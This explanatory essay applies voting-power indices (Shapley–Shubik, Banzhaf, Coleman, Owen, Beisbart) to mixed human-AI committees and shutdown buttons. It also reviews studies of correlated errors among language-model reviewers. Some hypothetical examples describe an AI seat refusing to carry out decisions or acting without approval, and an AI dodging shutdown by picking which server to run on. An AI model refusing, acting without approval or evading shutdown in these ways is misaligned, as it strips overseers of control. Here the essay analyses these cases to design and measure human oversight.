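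Napel reports that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies both these three axioms and efficiency, the requirement that all scores sum to 1. Pradeep Dubey proved this in 1975. In 1979 Dubey and Shapley proved that only the Banzhaf measure satisfies the three axioms when efficiency is replaced by the requirement that scores sum to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Napel admits that this requirement is artificial.

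The proofs start with games in which a coalition wins exactly when it includes every member of a particular group. People outside the group score zero because they have no swings, and those inside all score the same because their roles are identical. In a group of t members, efficiency therefore gives each member 1/t, while the Banzhaf condition gives each 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. The transfer axiom extends these scores to every other simple game.

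Suppose a power plant shuts down if either the shift lead or both technicians order it. This rule combines a game in which the lead decides alone with one in which the two technicians must agree. The lead scores 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, while each technician scores 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. A coalition that wins both games must include all three people, so under a rule that requires winning both, each person scores 1/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/4 on the Banzhaf measure. By transfer, the lead's score at the plant is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 on the Banzhaf measure. Each technician scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, respectively.

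Einy and Haimanko's *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* mentions an equivalent form of the transfer axiom that is easier to use. Under this form, a change in the rules changes each score by an amount that depends only on which coalitions start or stop winning. The human-consent rule changes one coalition from winning to losing, the three AI seats alone. Each human's Shapley–Shubik index rises by 1/20 and each AI seat's falls by 1/30, so the total gain of 1/10 equals the total loss. The Banzhaf measure rises by 1/16 for each human and falls by 1/16 for each AI seat, so the total falls by 1/16.

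A measure of control should certainly satisfy the null player axiom, which gives a score of zero to a human supervisor whose approval never changes the outcome. Symmetry is also reasonable, because it makes the score describe what a seat can do, and we can check separately whether a human holds that seat. The case for transfer is weaker. Felsenthal and Machover call it "by no means compelling", but it makes it easier to work out the effect of one change to a system. Both indices satisfy transfer, so the choice between them depends on the efficiency axiom.

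### When everyone's power falls

Efficiency means that the participants' power always adds up to the same total. The next table shows the effect when the example committee adopts stricter rules.

| Votes needed to approve | Shapley–Shubik: each human | Shapley–Shubik: each AI seat | Banzhaf: each human | Banzhaf: each AI seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Three, including at least one human | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/16 | 5/16 |
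| Four, including both humans | 7/20 | 1/10 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| All five | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

If the committee requires all five votes instead of three, each member is decisive in only one of the 16 combinations of the others' votes, down from six. The Banzhaf measure falls accordingly, but every Shapley–Shubik index is still 1/5. If the committee instead requires four votes including both humans', the humans' combined Shapley–Shubik share is 70 per cent, up from 40 per cent under the three-vote rule, although each human is decisive less often than under that rule. Each human also gains a veto, but neither index separates the power to stop a decision from the power to start one.

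Einy and Haimanko show that a much weaker condition than efficiency also has this effect. Their gain-loss axiom requires only that if one participant's power rises, someone else's must fall, no matter whose or by how much. Together with symmetry, transfer and the null player axiom, it leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index and multiples of it. So an index with those three properties that obeys the gain-loss axiom cannot show that everyone on a committee has lost power. They note that fixing the total is harmless when comparing participants in one game but may make comparisons between games invalid.

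Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, defends the Shapley–Shubik index's fixed total. In his model, players arrive at random times and each estimates their own chance of being pivotal. These estimates give the Shapley–Shubik index if players treat their own arrival time as random like everyone else's, and the Banzhaf measure if each player expects to arrive exactly halfway through while all the others arrive at random. The players cannot all be right in the second case, so Weber considers their expectations inconsistent. His objection depends on the players arriving in an order that makes only one of them pivotal. In a simultaneous vote, several people can be decisive at once, so their chances of being decisive can sum to more than 1 without inconsistency.

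Weber's criticism of the normalised Banzhaf index is stronger. In one of his examples, three large members hold 40, 30 and 20 votes, many small members share another 10, and a proposal needs 55. As the number of small members grows, the normalised indices of all three large members approach zero, because the small members' tiny scores add up to an ever larger total. Yet if the largest member gives a tiny part of its weight to the small ones, each large member's normalised index approaches 1/3 instead. The unnormalised measures are much more stable. They approach 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8 before the transfer and 1/2 each after it.

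Normalising can mislead in small groups as well. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of three members who must all agree. If a fourth member joins and three votes are still enough, each original member is decisive more often, and their Banzhaf measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8. But their normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so comparing the two rules by that index would wrongly show a loss of influence.

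*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to choosing an index for explaining the outputs of AI models, where the players are usually pieces of input data. Its comparison of principles also applies to committees. Both indices satisfy symmetry (which the guide splits into two principles) and the null player axiom. Of the classical principles, the Banzhaf measure fails only efficiency. Both indices also satisfy the success principle in games where adding members never lowers a coalition's value, which include all simple games. Success requires at least one player to have a nonzero score unless every coalition's value is zero.

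Neither index always satisfies counterfactuality, the principle that a player's score should match the effect of removing that player when everyone else is present. Naudot and colleagues point out that only an index defined as that effect is sure to satisfy it. This is a poor reason to prefer such an index for measuring control. If all five members of the example committee vote yes, removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome under either the plain or the human-consent rule, so every member would score zero despite having several swings.

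### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover trace much of the confusion about the two indices to two different ideas of power. I-power is a member's influence over whether a decision passes. P-power is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that goes to the winning coalition. Penrose and Banzhaf were trying to measure influence, while Shapley and Shubik's index came from the theory of dividing a prize, where a fixed total makes sense.

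For most decisions about AI systems, influence is the more relevant idea. If a committee shuts down a dangerous system, people who voted against the shutdown also benefit, and the winning side cannot divide the added safety among its members. James Coleman criticized the Shapley–Shubik index on these grounds in 1971, writing that the usual issue is "the problem of controlling the action of the collectivity", whose consequences the winners cannot divide as they please.

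Felsenthal and Machover list further difficulties with treating all voting power as a share of a prize. The theory assumes that members bargain and make binding agreements beforehand, which makes no sense for a secret ballot. It also leaves no place for abstention as a rational choice, and it cannot handle games that are not proper, such as the plant's stop button, which any one of three people can press. These objections apply to the prize interpretation, since we can still calculate the Shapley–Shubik index for the stop button. Each person gets 1/3, but that number is hard to interpret as a share of a prize.

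Both indices can measure influence, so the distinction does not fully separate them. Straffin derived the Shapley–Shubik index as a member's chance of being decisive when members share an inclination. Napel gives another reason to treat it as a measure of influence. The Banzhaf measure suits a fixed proposal that members can only accept or reject, but members often negotiate over what the proposal will say. If they join in order of enthusiasm, the member who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those needed and can demand the most concessions. The Shapley–Shubik index then describes influence over the content of the decision. A human reviewer who can have an AI system's plan rewritten before approving it has this kind of influence.

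Even for dividing a prize, the nucleolus is a serious alternative to the Shapley–Shubik index. It divides a sum so that the most dissatisfied coalition is as little dissatisfied as possible, and Napel argues that it rests on a more natural model of bargaining. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can define P-power coherently, though they consider the Shapley–Shubik index the best candidate if someone can.

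In 1995 they called the Shapley–Shubik index the only reasonable one, because a member who takes over another's votes can appear to lose power on the normalised Banzhaf index. In one example, the member's index falls from 11/23 to 17/36. Three years later they came to favour the Banzhaf measure, having realised that normalising causes the problem. The member's unnormalised measure rises from 33/64 to 34/64, and the normalised index falls only because other members gain as well.

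### Which index to use

The unnormalised Banzhaf measure is the better choice for finding out whether people gain or lose influence when a structure changes, because it can show that everybody has lost influence. The most common questions about human control are of this kind, such as what happens to the human reviewers when an AI system gets a vote or a committee raises its threshold.

The Shapley–Shubik index is suitable for comparing participants within one structure when they negotiate the content of a decision or divide a fixed amount, or when there is good reason to think that humans and AI systems judge proposals by the same standard. It can't show that the total amount of influence has changed. The normalised Banzhaf index is suitable for comparing two participants in the same game, because normalising preserves the ratio between their scores, but not for comparing one participant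 across different games.

Naudot and colleagues recommend asking what would change under a different index. Calculating both indices for a small committee takes only a few minutes. If a human ranks above an AI system on one index and below it on the other, an analyst should report both scores and the voting assumption behind each.

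## Separating the power to start from the power to stop

A person who can stop something and a person who can start it may get the same score on both indices. Suppose three supervisors oversee an AI system, and engineers can wire its shutdown button in two ways. The all-press button shuts the system down only if all three supervisors press it, while the one-press button shuts it down if any one of them does.

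The one-press button works like the stop button at the power plant, so each supervisor has one swing. The all-press button also gives each supervisor one swing, which occurs when both of the others have pressed. Each supervisor therefore scores 1/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/4 on the Banzhaf measure with either button.

If each supervisor independently has a 90 per cent chance of pressing in time in an emergency, the one-press button works 99.9 per cent of the time and the all-press button only about 73 per cent. But the one-press button is easier to set off by mistake. If each supervisor has a 1 per cent chance of pressing needlessly on a given day, the one-press button causes a needless shutdown on about 3 days in 100, compared with one day in a million for the all-press button.

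Engineers call these arrangements parallel and series systems. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, list equivalent terms from reliability theory and the theory of simple games. A winning coalition corresponds to a path set, a group of parts that keeps a machine working even if all the others fail. A blocking coalition corresponds to a cut set, a group of parts whose failure stops the machine.

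### Why the scores are the same

The two buttons are dual games. In the dual of a game, a coalition wins exactly when it can block in the original, which means that everyone outside the coalition would lose without it:

v*(S) = 1 − v(N \ S)

Here v is the original game, v* is its dual, N is the set of all participants and N \ S is everyone outside S. With the all-press button, any supervisor can block a shutdown by not pressing. The winning coalitions of the all-press game's dual are therefore all those with at least one supervisor, the same as for the one-press button.

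*Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) notes that the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf scores of any simple game equal those of its dual. The proof pairs each swing in one game with a swing in the other. Suppose participant i has a swing at S, so S loses and S ∪ {i} wins. Let T be everyone who is neither i nor in S. In the dual game:

- T loses, because the participants outside T are S ∪ {i}, who win in the original.
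- T ∪ {i} wins, because the participants outside it are S, who lose in the original.

So i has a swing at T in the dual. Different S give different T, and the dual of the dual is the original game, so i has equally many swings in both. The Banzhaf measure gives every swing the same weight, so it is the same in both games. The Shapley–Shubik index gives a swing at a coalition of s members the weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. If S has s members, T has n − s − 1, and swapping these two numbers doesn't change the weight, so this index is also the same in both games.

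*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) treats this property as an axiom, called self-duality. Together with efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and a transfer axiom restricted to games in which nobody has a veto, it singles out the Shapley–Shubik index. Self-duality is a drawback in a measure of oversight, because any index that satisfies it must give the supervisors the same scores with both buttons.

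### Coleman's three measures

The sociologist James Coleman proposed measures that do separate the two powers. They are best known from his 1971 article, of which Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, is an earlier version. Two of them score a member and the third scores the whole body:

- Power to prevent = the member's swings ÷ the number of winning coalitions
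- Power to initiate = the member's swings ÷ the number of losing coalitions
- Power to act = the number of winning coalitions ÷ the number of all coalitions

A member's power to prevent is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left. Its power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined. Both shares have the same numerator, the member's number of swings, because each swing links a losing coalition without the member to the winning coalition formed when the member joins.

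| | All must press | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Swings for each supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 1/7 |
| Power to initiate | 1/7 | 1 |
| Power to act | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf measure | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each member's power to prevent with one button equals their power to initiate with the other. The same is true of every game and its dual, because a coalition wins in the dual exactly when everyone outside it loses in the original. The number of winning coalitions in one game therefore equals the number of losing coalitions in the other, and each member has the same number of swings in both.

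*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) recounts two of Coleman's examples that work like the one-press button. Anyone in a building can raise the fire alarm, and any farmer beside a stream can pollute it. Each farmer has a power to initiate of 1 and almost no power to prevent. Similarly, if ten people each held a copy of an AI model and any of them could publish it alone, each would have a power to initiate of 1 but a power to prevent of only 1/1,023.

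At the other extreme, Coleman found that the original voting rule of the UN Security Council had nearly immobilised it. The Council had 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If we ignore abstentions, 57 of its 2,048 coalitions could win, so its power to act was 2.8 per cent. Coleman also found that enlarging the Council reduced this power further. With 15 members and nine votes needed, it is 2.6 per cent.

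### Are these measures just the Banzhaf measure again?

Napel describes Coleman's two member measures as inessential rescalings of the Banzhaf measure. Leech disagrees, although he gives the equations that connect them. If β is a member's Banzhaf measure, P the power to prevent, I the power to initiate and A the body's power to act, then:

β = 2PA = 2I(1 − A)

The Banzhaf measure is also the harmonic mean of P and I, which is 2/(1/P + 1/I). For both buttons, that is 2/(1 + 7) = 1/4.

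Napel is right about comparisons within one game. Each of Coleman's measures divides every member's swings by the same number, so both rank the members as the Banzhaf measure does, and all three become identical once we rescale them to sum to 1. But to compare two rules, we need to know how many coalitions win under each, and we can't always work that out from the Banzhaf scores. The two buttons, for example, have the same Banzhaf scores but very different numbers of winning coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover point out that we can calculate both of a member's Coleman measures from the member's Banzhaf measure and the body's power to act, so an analyst who has the Banzhaf measures needs only one more number.

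The three measures are equal when exactly half of all coalitions win, as under the example committee's plain rule, where every seat has 3/8 on each. The distinction between them matters when a body requires more than half of the votes, and just as much when fewer than half are enough, as with the one-press button. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) asserts that it matters only in the first case, and so uses Coleman's measures only for the parliament's election of a president, which had a 60 per cent quota.

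Coleman's power to act also provides a formal measure of "decisiveness", which *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) calls for. That paper notes that its own measure gives the same result for nine members who must all agree as for nine who decide by majority. The power to act is 1/512 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

### Vetoes on the example committee

When the example committee moved from requiring any three votes to requiring four, including both humans' votes, each human gained a veto but scored lower on the Banzhaf measure. Coleman's measures show these two changes separately. Each human's power to prevent action rose from 3/8 to 1, while their power to initiate it fell from 3/8 to 1/7. The committee's power to act fell from 1/2 to 1/8.

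They also help when one of the AI systems carries out the committee's decisions. The next table uses the human-consent rule and the target "the proposal takes effect", with the same three assumptions about A1.

| What A1 can do | A1: prevent | A1: initiate | H1: prevent | H1: initiate | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only vote | 5/15 = 0.33 | 5/17 = 0.29 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 7/17 = 0.41 | 15/32 = 0.47 |
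| Refuse to carry out a proposal | 10/10 = 1 | 10/22 = 0.45 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/22 = 0.18 | 10/32 = 0.31 |
| Refuse, or act without approval | 16/16 = 1 | 16/16 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

Once A1 can refuse, it has a veto, because no proposal takes effect without it. A reader could not tell this from its Banzhaf measure of 10/16. H1 loses more than half of the power to initiate but only a little of the power to prevent. A1 still needs allies, since its power to initiate is only 0.45. Leech gives the United States as a real example, because the International Monetary Fund's voting rules guarantee it a veto over certain important decisions but do not let it make them alone.

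### When blocking is weaker than forcing the opposite

In an ordinary vote, a coalition that can block an approval can also force a rejection. If its members all vote no, the proposal fails even if everyone else votes yes. This works because a no vote never helps a proposal. In other situations, the best way to prevent an outcome depends on what someone else is doing at that moment.

Suppose an AI system can run on either of two servers, and a supervisor who wants to shut it down has time to cut the power to only one. They choose simultaneously. The AI system cannot force the outcome "the system keeps running", because the supervisor may cut the power to the server it is using. By definition, this means the supervisor can block that outcome. But the supervisor cannot force a shutdown, because the AI system may be on the other server.

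This has the same structure as Ann and Ben choosing their shirts at the same time, which game theorists call matching pennies. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, uses it to prove that when one side cannot force an outcome, the other side may still be unable to prevent it. For each server the AI system could choose, the supervisor has a choice that counters it, but no single choice counters both.

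The implication does hold in the other direction. A coalition that can force the opposite of an outcome can always block that outcome, since two separate coalitions cannot force incompatible results. In *Beyond Ability*, Wang uses the name α-duality for the condition under which blocking and forcing the opposite amount to the same thing. For every coalition C and every set of outcomes X:

C can force X if and only if the others cannot force the opposite of X

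*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) calls a two-player structure determined if, for each set of outcomes, either the first player can force the outcome to fall in that set or the second can force it to fall outside. Both shutdown buttons meet this condition, but the two servers don't.

The gap can make Coleman's power to prevent misleading. Only the supervisor and the AI system together can force "the system keeps running", so the supervisor's power to prevent it is 1. That value suggests a reliable off switch, but the system keeps running half the time if both choose at random. A separate table for "the system shuts down" shows the problem. Again, only the two together can force the outcome, so the supervisor's power to initiate a shutdown is 1/3, whereas it would be 1 with a reliable off switch. Analysts should therefore draw up a table for each of the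 two opposite outcomes whenever people and AI systems act simultaneously or cannot see what the others have done.

### Which numbers to report

For a shutdown, the target should be "the system has shut down". The most useful numbers are each person's power to initiate, the AI system's power to prevent, and the structure's power to act. The AI system's power to prevent should be zero, so that no shutdown depends on its cooperation. A high power to act means many combinations of people can stop the system. This is desirable if a missed shutdown would be worse than a needless one.

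People usually want the release of an AI model to be hard to start and easy to block, the opposite of what they want when stopping a dangerous system. The numbers to report are each person's power to prevent the release, each AI system's power to initiate it and the group's power to act. The power to act should be fairly low if a release is hard to reverse. A button that works only when everyone presses it might therefore be a good way to release a model, though it would be a poor way to stop a dangerous system.

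A member has a veto exactly when their power to prevent is 1. A score of 0.9 means that one winning coalition in ten can do without that member, so they have no veto. A report of a veto should also give the member's power to initiate, because a veto alone does not let its holder get anything done. It should include the body's power to act as well, since adding vetoes can leave the body unable to decide anything.

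These numbers depend on how the analyst words the target. If the table is for "the system keeps running" instead of "the system has shut down", a person's ability to stop the system appears under the power to prevent. As long as blocking an outcome is equivalent to forcing its opposite, the two tables contain the same information with the labels swapped.

### What Coleman's measures leave out

Coleman's member measures are calculated for one member at a time, so they can miss a veto that several members hold together. Under the human-consent rule, the two humans together can block any approval, but each one's power to prevent is only 7/15.

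The measures also treat all coalitions as equally likely. The one-press button has a power to act of 7/8, which is the chance of a shutdown if each supervisor tosses a coin to decide whether to press. If supervisors reliably respond to emergencies, a shutdown in an emergency is almost certain. The power to act also does not distinguish a shutdown that prevents an accident from one that somebody causes by pressing the button by accident.

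Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, object to every measure that counts only swings. If three members decide by majority and all vote yes, none of them is decisive, because the proposal would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted no. But it would be odd to conclude that nobody helped to pass it. Abizadeh and Vetta therefore consider the three votes that could have resulted if one member had voted no. Each member is decisive in two of these, so each scores 2/3 for the unanimous vote. If nobody is decisive after one member's vote is changed, they repeat the step.

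Their objection is convincing when we ask who shares responsibility for a past outcome, such as a release that every reviewer approved, but it matters less when we ask what people could still start or stop. Their measure also treats yes and no outcomes alike, so it again gives the supervisors the same score with either button.

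## Scoring humans as a group when AI systems act alike

Questions about human control are usually about what the humans can do together, but the standard indices score one participant at a time. Under the human-consent rule, the two humans on the example committee can together stop any approval, but neither H1's score nor H2's shows this. We can score a group by adding its members' scores, treating the group as a single participant, or using an index designed for groups that exist before the vote. These methods can give quite different results, all of which depend on whether the AI seats act separately or alike.

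### Adding up the members' scores

Adding Shapley–Shubik indices makes sense because every joining order has exactly one pivotal member. The humans' total is the share of joining orders in which that member is human. With five separate seats, that share is the earlier 2/5 under the plain rule and 1/2 under the human-consent rule.

Banzhaf measures can't be added in this way. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, point out that the sum counts a vote more than once if several members are decisive in it, and they call the idea of a group's total influence "rather meaningless". Under the plain rule, the three AI seats' measures sum to 9/8, which is greater than 1 and so can't be a probability.

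*Groups Can Make a Difference* (Beisbart, 2008) defines the voting power of a group directly. A group is critical if, given everyone else's votes, the proposal would pass with all of the group's members in favour and fail with all of them against. The group's power is the probability that it is critical. On the example committee under the plain rule, the humans are critical whenever the AI seats split, because one or two AI votes are enough to pass the proposal if all the humans vote for it, but not if they all vote against it. If the AI seats vote by coin toss, they split in six of the eight possible cases.

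| Group | Rule | Sum of members' Banzhaf measures | Probability that the group is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Plain | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Three AI seats | Plain | 9/8 | 1 |
| Two humans | Human consent | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Three AI seats | Human consent | 15/16 | 3/4 |

The two columns agree for the humans because, as Beisbart shows, the sum is correct for any group of two when everyone votes by coin toss. For larger groups, the sum can be wrong enough to reverse a comparison. Under the human-consent rule, for example, the sums put the AI seats slightly ahead of the humans, although the humans as a group are critical more often. The humans can change the outcome unless all three AI seats vote no, while the AI seats can change it only if at least one human votes yes.

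Beisbart's measure also works when votes are not coin tosses. In an example he credits to G. Wilmers, five members decide by simple majority but never split 3–2, and all other combinations of votes are equally likely. No single member is ever decisive, but any two members are critical half the time. A committee of humans and AI systems that always decides by wide margins could be similar, with no human ever able to change a result alone but pairs of humans often able to.

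### Treating a group as a bloc

If the members of a group always act alike, we can replace them with one participant, a bloc, that holds all their votes. When everyone else votes by coin toss, the bloc's Banzhaf measure equals Beisbart's probability for the group. The bloc's Shapley–Shubik index can differ from the sum of its members' indices.

Suppose the three AI seats run one model with the same inputs and settings, so they always vote alike. Under the plain rule, their three votes are enough to approve anything and the humans' two votes are not. The AI bloc therefore scores 1 and the humans 0, although nobody has changed the voting rule.

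Under the human-consent rule, the AI bloc needs one human, and the humans cannot approve anything without the bloc. The bloc and the two humans can join in six orders. The bloc is pivotal in the four orders in which it joins second or third, so it scores 2/3. Each human is pivotal only in the one order in which they join second, immediately after the bloc, so each scores 1/6.

The humans might also act as a bloc, for example because they agree on a position before every meeting. The table gives their combined Shapley–Shubik share in all four cases.

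| Who acts as a bloc | Plain rule | Human-consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Only the humans | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Only the AI seats | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both sides | 0 | 1/2 |

The humans' share under the human-consent rule ranges from 1/3 to 3/4, depending on who acts together. It is lowest when a united AI bloc faces two separate humans, because the bloc needs only one of them and either will do. The humans can jointly block any approval in all four cases, even when their share is low, so an analyst should report this veto separately.

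Naudot and colleagues warn that a different grouping creates a different game, so scores under two groupings are not directly comparable. The scores 1/2 and 1/3 come from two descriptions of the same committee, and the difference between them does not mean that power moved from the humans to the AI systems. The analyst has to find out which description is accurate.

### The Owen value

A bloc's score tells us nothing about the members inside it. In 1977 Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley–Shubik index to participants who belong to groups but remain separate participants. The result, the Owen value, works in two stages. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, describe the first as bargaining among the groups, each acting as one player, and the second as bargaining inside each group over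 its share. For participant i:

ωᵢ = Σ Σ [t!(m − t − 1)! / m!] × [k!(u − k − 1)! / u!] × [v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K)]

There are m groups, and i's group has u members. The first sum runs over every collection of t other groups, whose members together make up Q. The second runs over every set K of k other members of i's group. The two fractions are the Shapley–Shubik weights for the groups and for the members of i's group.

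The formula amounts to counting only the joining orders in which each group's members join consecutively. With the humans as one group and the AI seats as the other, 24 of the committee's 120 orders qualify. Under the human-consent rule, if the AI seats join first, the first human to follow is pivotal. If the humans join first, the first AI seat to follow is pivotal. Each case covers half of the 24 orders, so the two humans share 1/2 equally and the three AI seats share the other 1/2, which gives each human 1/4 and each AI seat 1/6. These scores are the same as without groups, but only because the two sides' totals were already equal. Under the plain rule, each AI seat gets 1/3 and the humans get nothing.

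The second stage matters more when the members of a group have different abilities. Suppose again that A1 carries out the committee's decisions and can refuse, and that the target is "the proposal takes effect" under the human-consent rule.

| Seat | Shapley–Shubik index, no groups | Owen value, humans and AI seats as groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each human | 3/20 | 1/4 |
| A1 | 17/30 | 1/2 |
| A2 or A3 | 1/15 | 0 |

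The humans' total rises from 3/10 to 1/2 because each side now needs the other. A1 holds the AI side's entire 1/2, because once both humans are in favour, only A1's agreement is still needed, and the votes of A2 and A3 make no difference.

According to Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues, Owen's model leaves out alliances between part of one group and part of another. This is why A2 and A3 score zero. Either of them can be decisive alongside A1 and a single human, but the model excludes that combination. The Owen value is therefore a poor choice for a committee where a human and an AI reviewer often side with each other against their colleagues.

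The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's Shapley–Shubik index as a bloc. The Owen value therefore gives the humans the same total power as treating each group as a bloc, and adds only how that power is divided among them. Owen's corresponding version of the Banzhaf measure does not keep the totals equal. On the example committee under the human-consent rule, it gives each AI seat 1/8, or 3/8 in all, although the AI bloc has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2.

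### Two blocs can score only 0, 1/2 or 1

If the humans and the AI systems each act as a bloc, the only facts about the rule that still matter are whether the humans can force the outcome alone and whether the AI systems can. The two blocs together always can, and a coalition with no members never can. That leaves four possible games, and in each of them the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf measure give the same scores.

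| Can the humans force it alone? | Can the AI systems force it alone? | Humans' score | AI systems' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The result holds for any number of seats and any voting weights. Two humans can only score 0, 1/2 or 1, whether they oversee three AI systems or three thousand. A power index is meant to turn yes-or-no facts into degrees, but here it only restates the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

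It even loses some information, because a score of 1/2 can mean either that the outcome needs both sides' consent or that each side can force it alone. These two games are duals, like the two shutdown buttons, and Coleman's measures again distinguish between them.

Intermediate scores appear when one side is divided. With an AI bloc and two separate humans, the humans' combined Shapley–Shubik share can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 or 1. Averaging scores over many decisions, only some of which the humans control, also produces intermediate values. But if an analyst has only one decision to assess and believes that each side is united, the two yes-or-no answers are more informative than the index.

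### How alike AI systems are in practice

Copies of one model with the same inputs vote almost as a bloc, so a committee might give each AI seat a model from a different developer. Several studies have measured how independent such models' mistakes are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people who had already labelled each pair. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they err on exactly the same items.

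A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes for k voters:

Equivalent independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this measure, the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Three AI seats with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7, and adding more seats could never raise the figure above 2.6. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

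The nine models were worth only about 2.7 votes even on the sentence pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. So most of the result does not come from the ambiguity of some pairs, where an "error" could be a defensible minority opinion. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and these panels were worth 5.8 votes on the same task.

Choosing different developers helped little. Models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at a mistake that matters more directly for oversight, in which two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, and judged what each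 model accepted partly from its internal activity. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

Probability that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9 per cent of the false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another method, different-family pairs jointly accepted slightly more false claims than same-family pairs, 8.9 per cent against 8.4. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint mistakes only from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Independent errors would give 1 per cent. A committee may therefore gain more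 from a more accurate AI reviewer than from one made by a different company.

More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of 15 models, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

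These results are strong evidence against counting AI seats as independent merely because they run different models. They don't justify treating the seats as a bloc either, since a correlation of 0.39 is far below 1. Most of the tests used questions with one accepted answer, so AI reviewers that judge plans or policies might agree more or less often.

### Between independent seats and a bloc

Beisbart's measure also applies to the cases in between. Under the plain rule, the humans are critical exactly when the three AI seats split, so their group power is the probability of a split. In a split, two of the three pairs of AI seats disagree, so this probability is half the sum of the three pairs' disagreement rates. If each AI seat votes yes half the time and every pair of votes has correlation r, it is 3(1 − r)/4. The humans' group power is therefore 0.75 if the AI seats vote independently,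 0.46 if r is 0.39, and 0 if the AI seats always agree.

This calculation uses the correlation between votes, whereas the studies measured correlations between errors. Accurate reviewers vote alike even if their errors are independent. Suppose each AI seat is right 90 per cent of the time and half of all proposals deserve approval. With independent errors, the seats split on only 27 per cent of proposals, so the humans' group power is 0.27. That low number isn't alarming in itself, because when the AI seats agree, they are usually right. To find out whether the humans could correct a mistake, an analyst should repeat the calculation using only proposals that ought to fail.

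Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise figures cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but even the low end of Chen's range, 3 per cent, is above the prediction.

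The same difficulty affects the example committee under the human-consent rule, where the humans are critical unless all three AI seats vote no. Suppose each AI seat votes yes half the time and no two seats' votes are correlated. If all three seats vote independently, the humans' group power is 7/8. If the number of yes votes is always odd, at least one AI seat always votes yes, and the humans' power is 1. If the number is always even, all three vote no a quarter of the time, and the humans' power is 3/4. To measure this, a committee should record how often all its AI seats vote no together, as well as how often each pair votes the same way.

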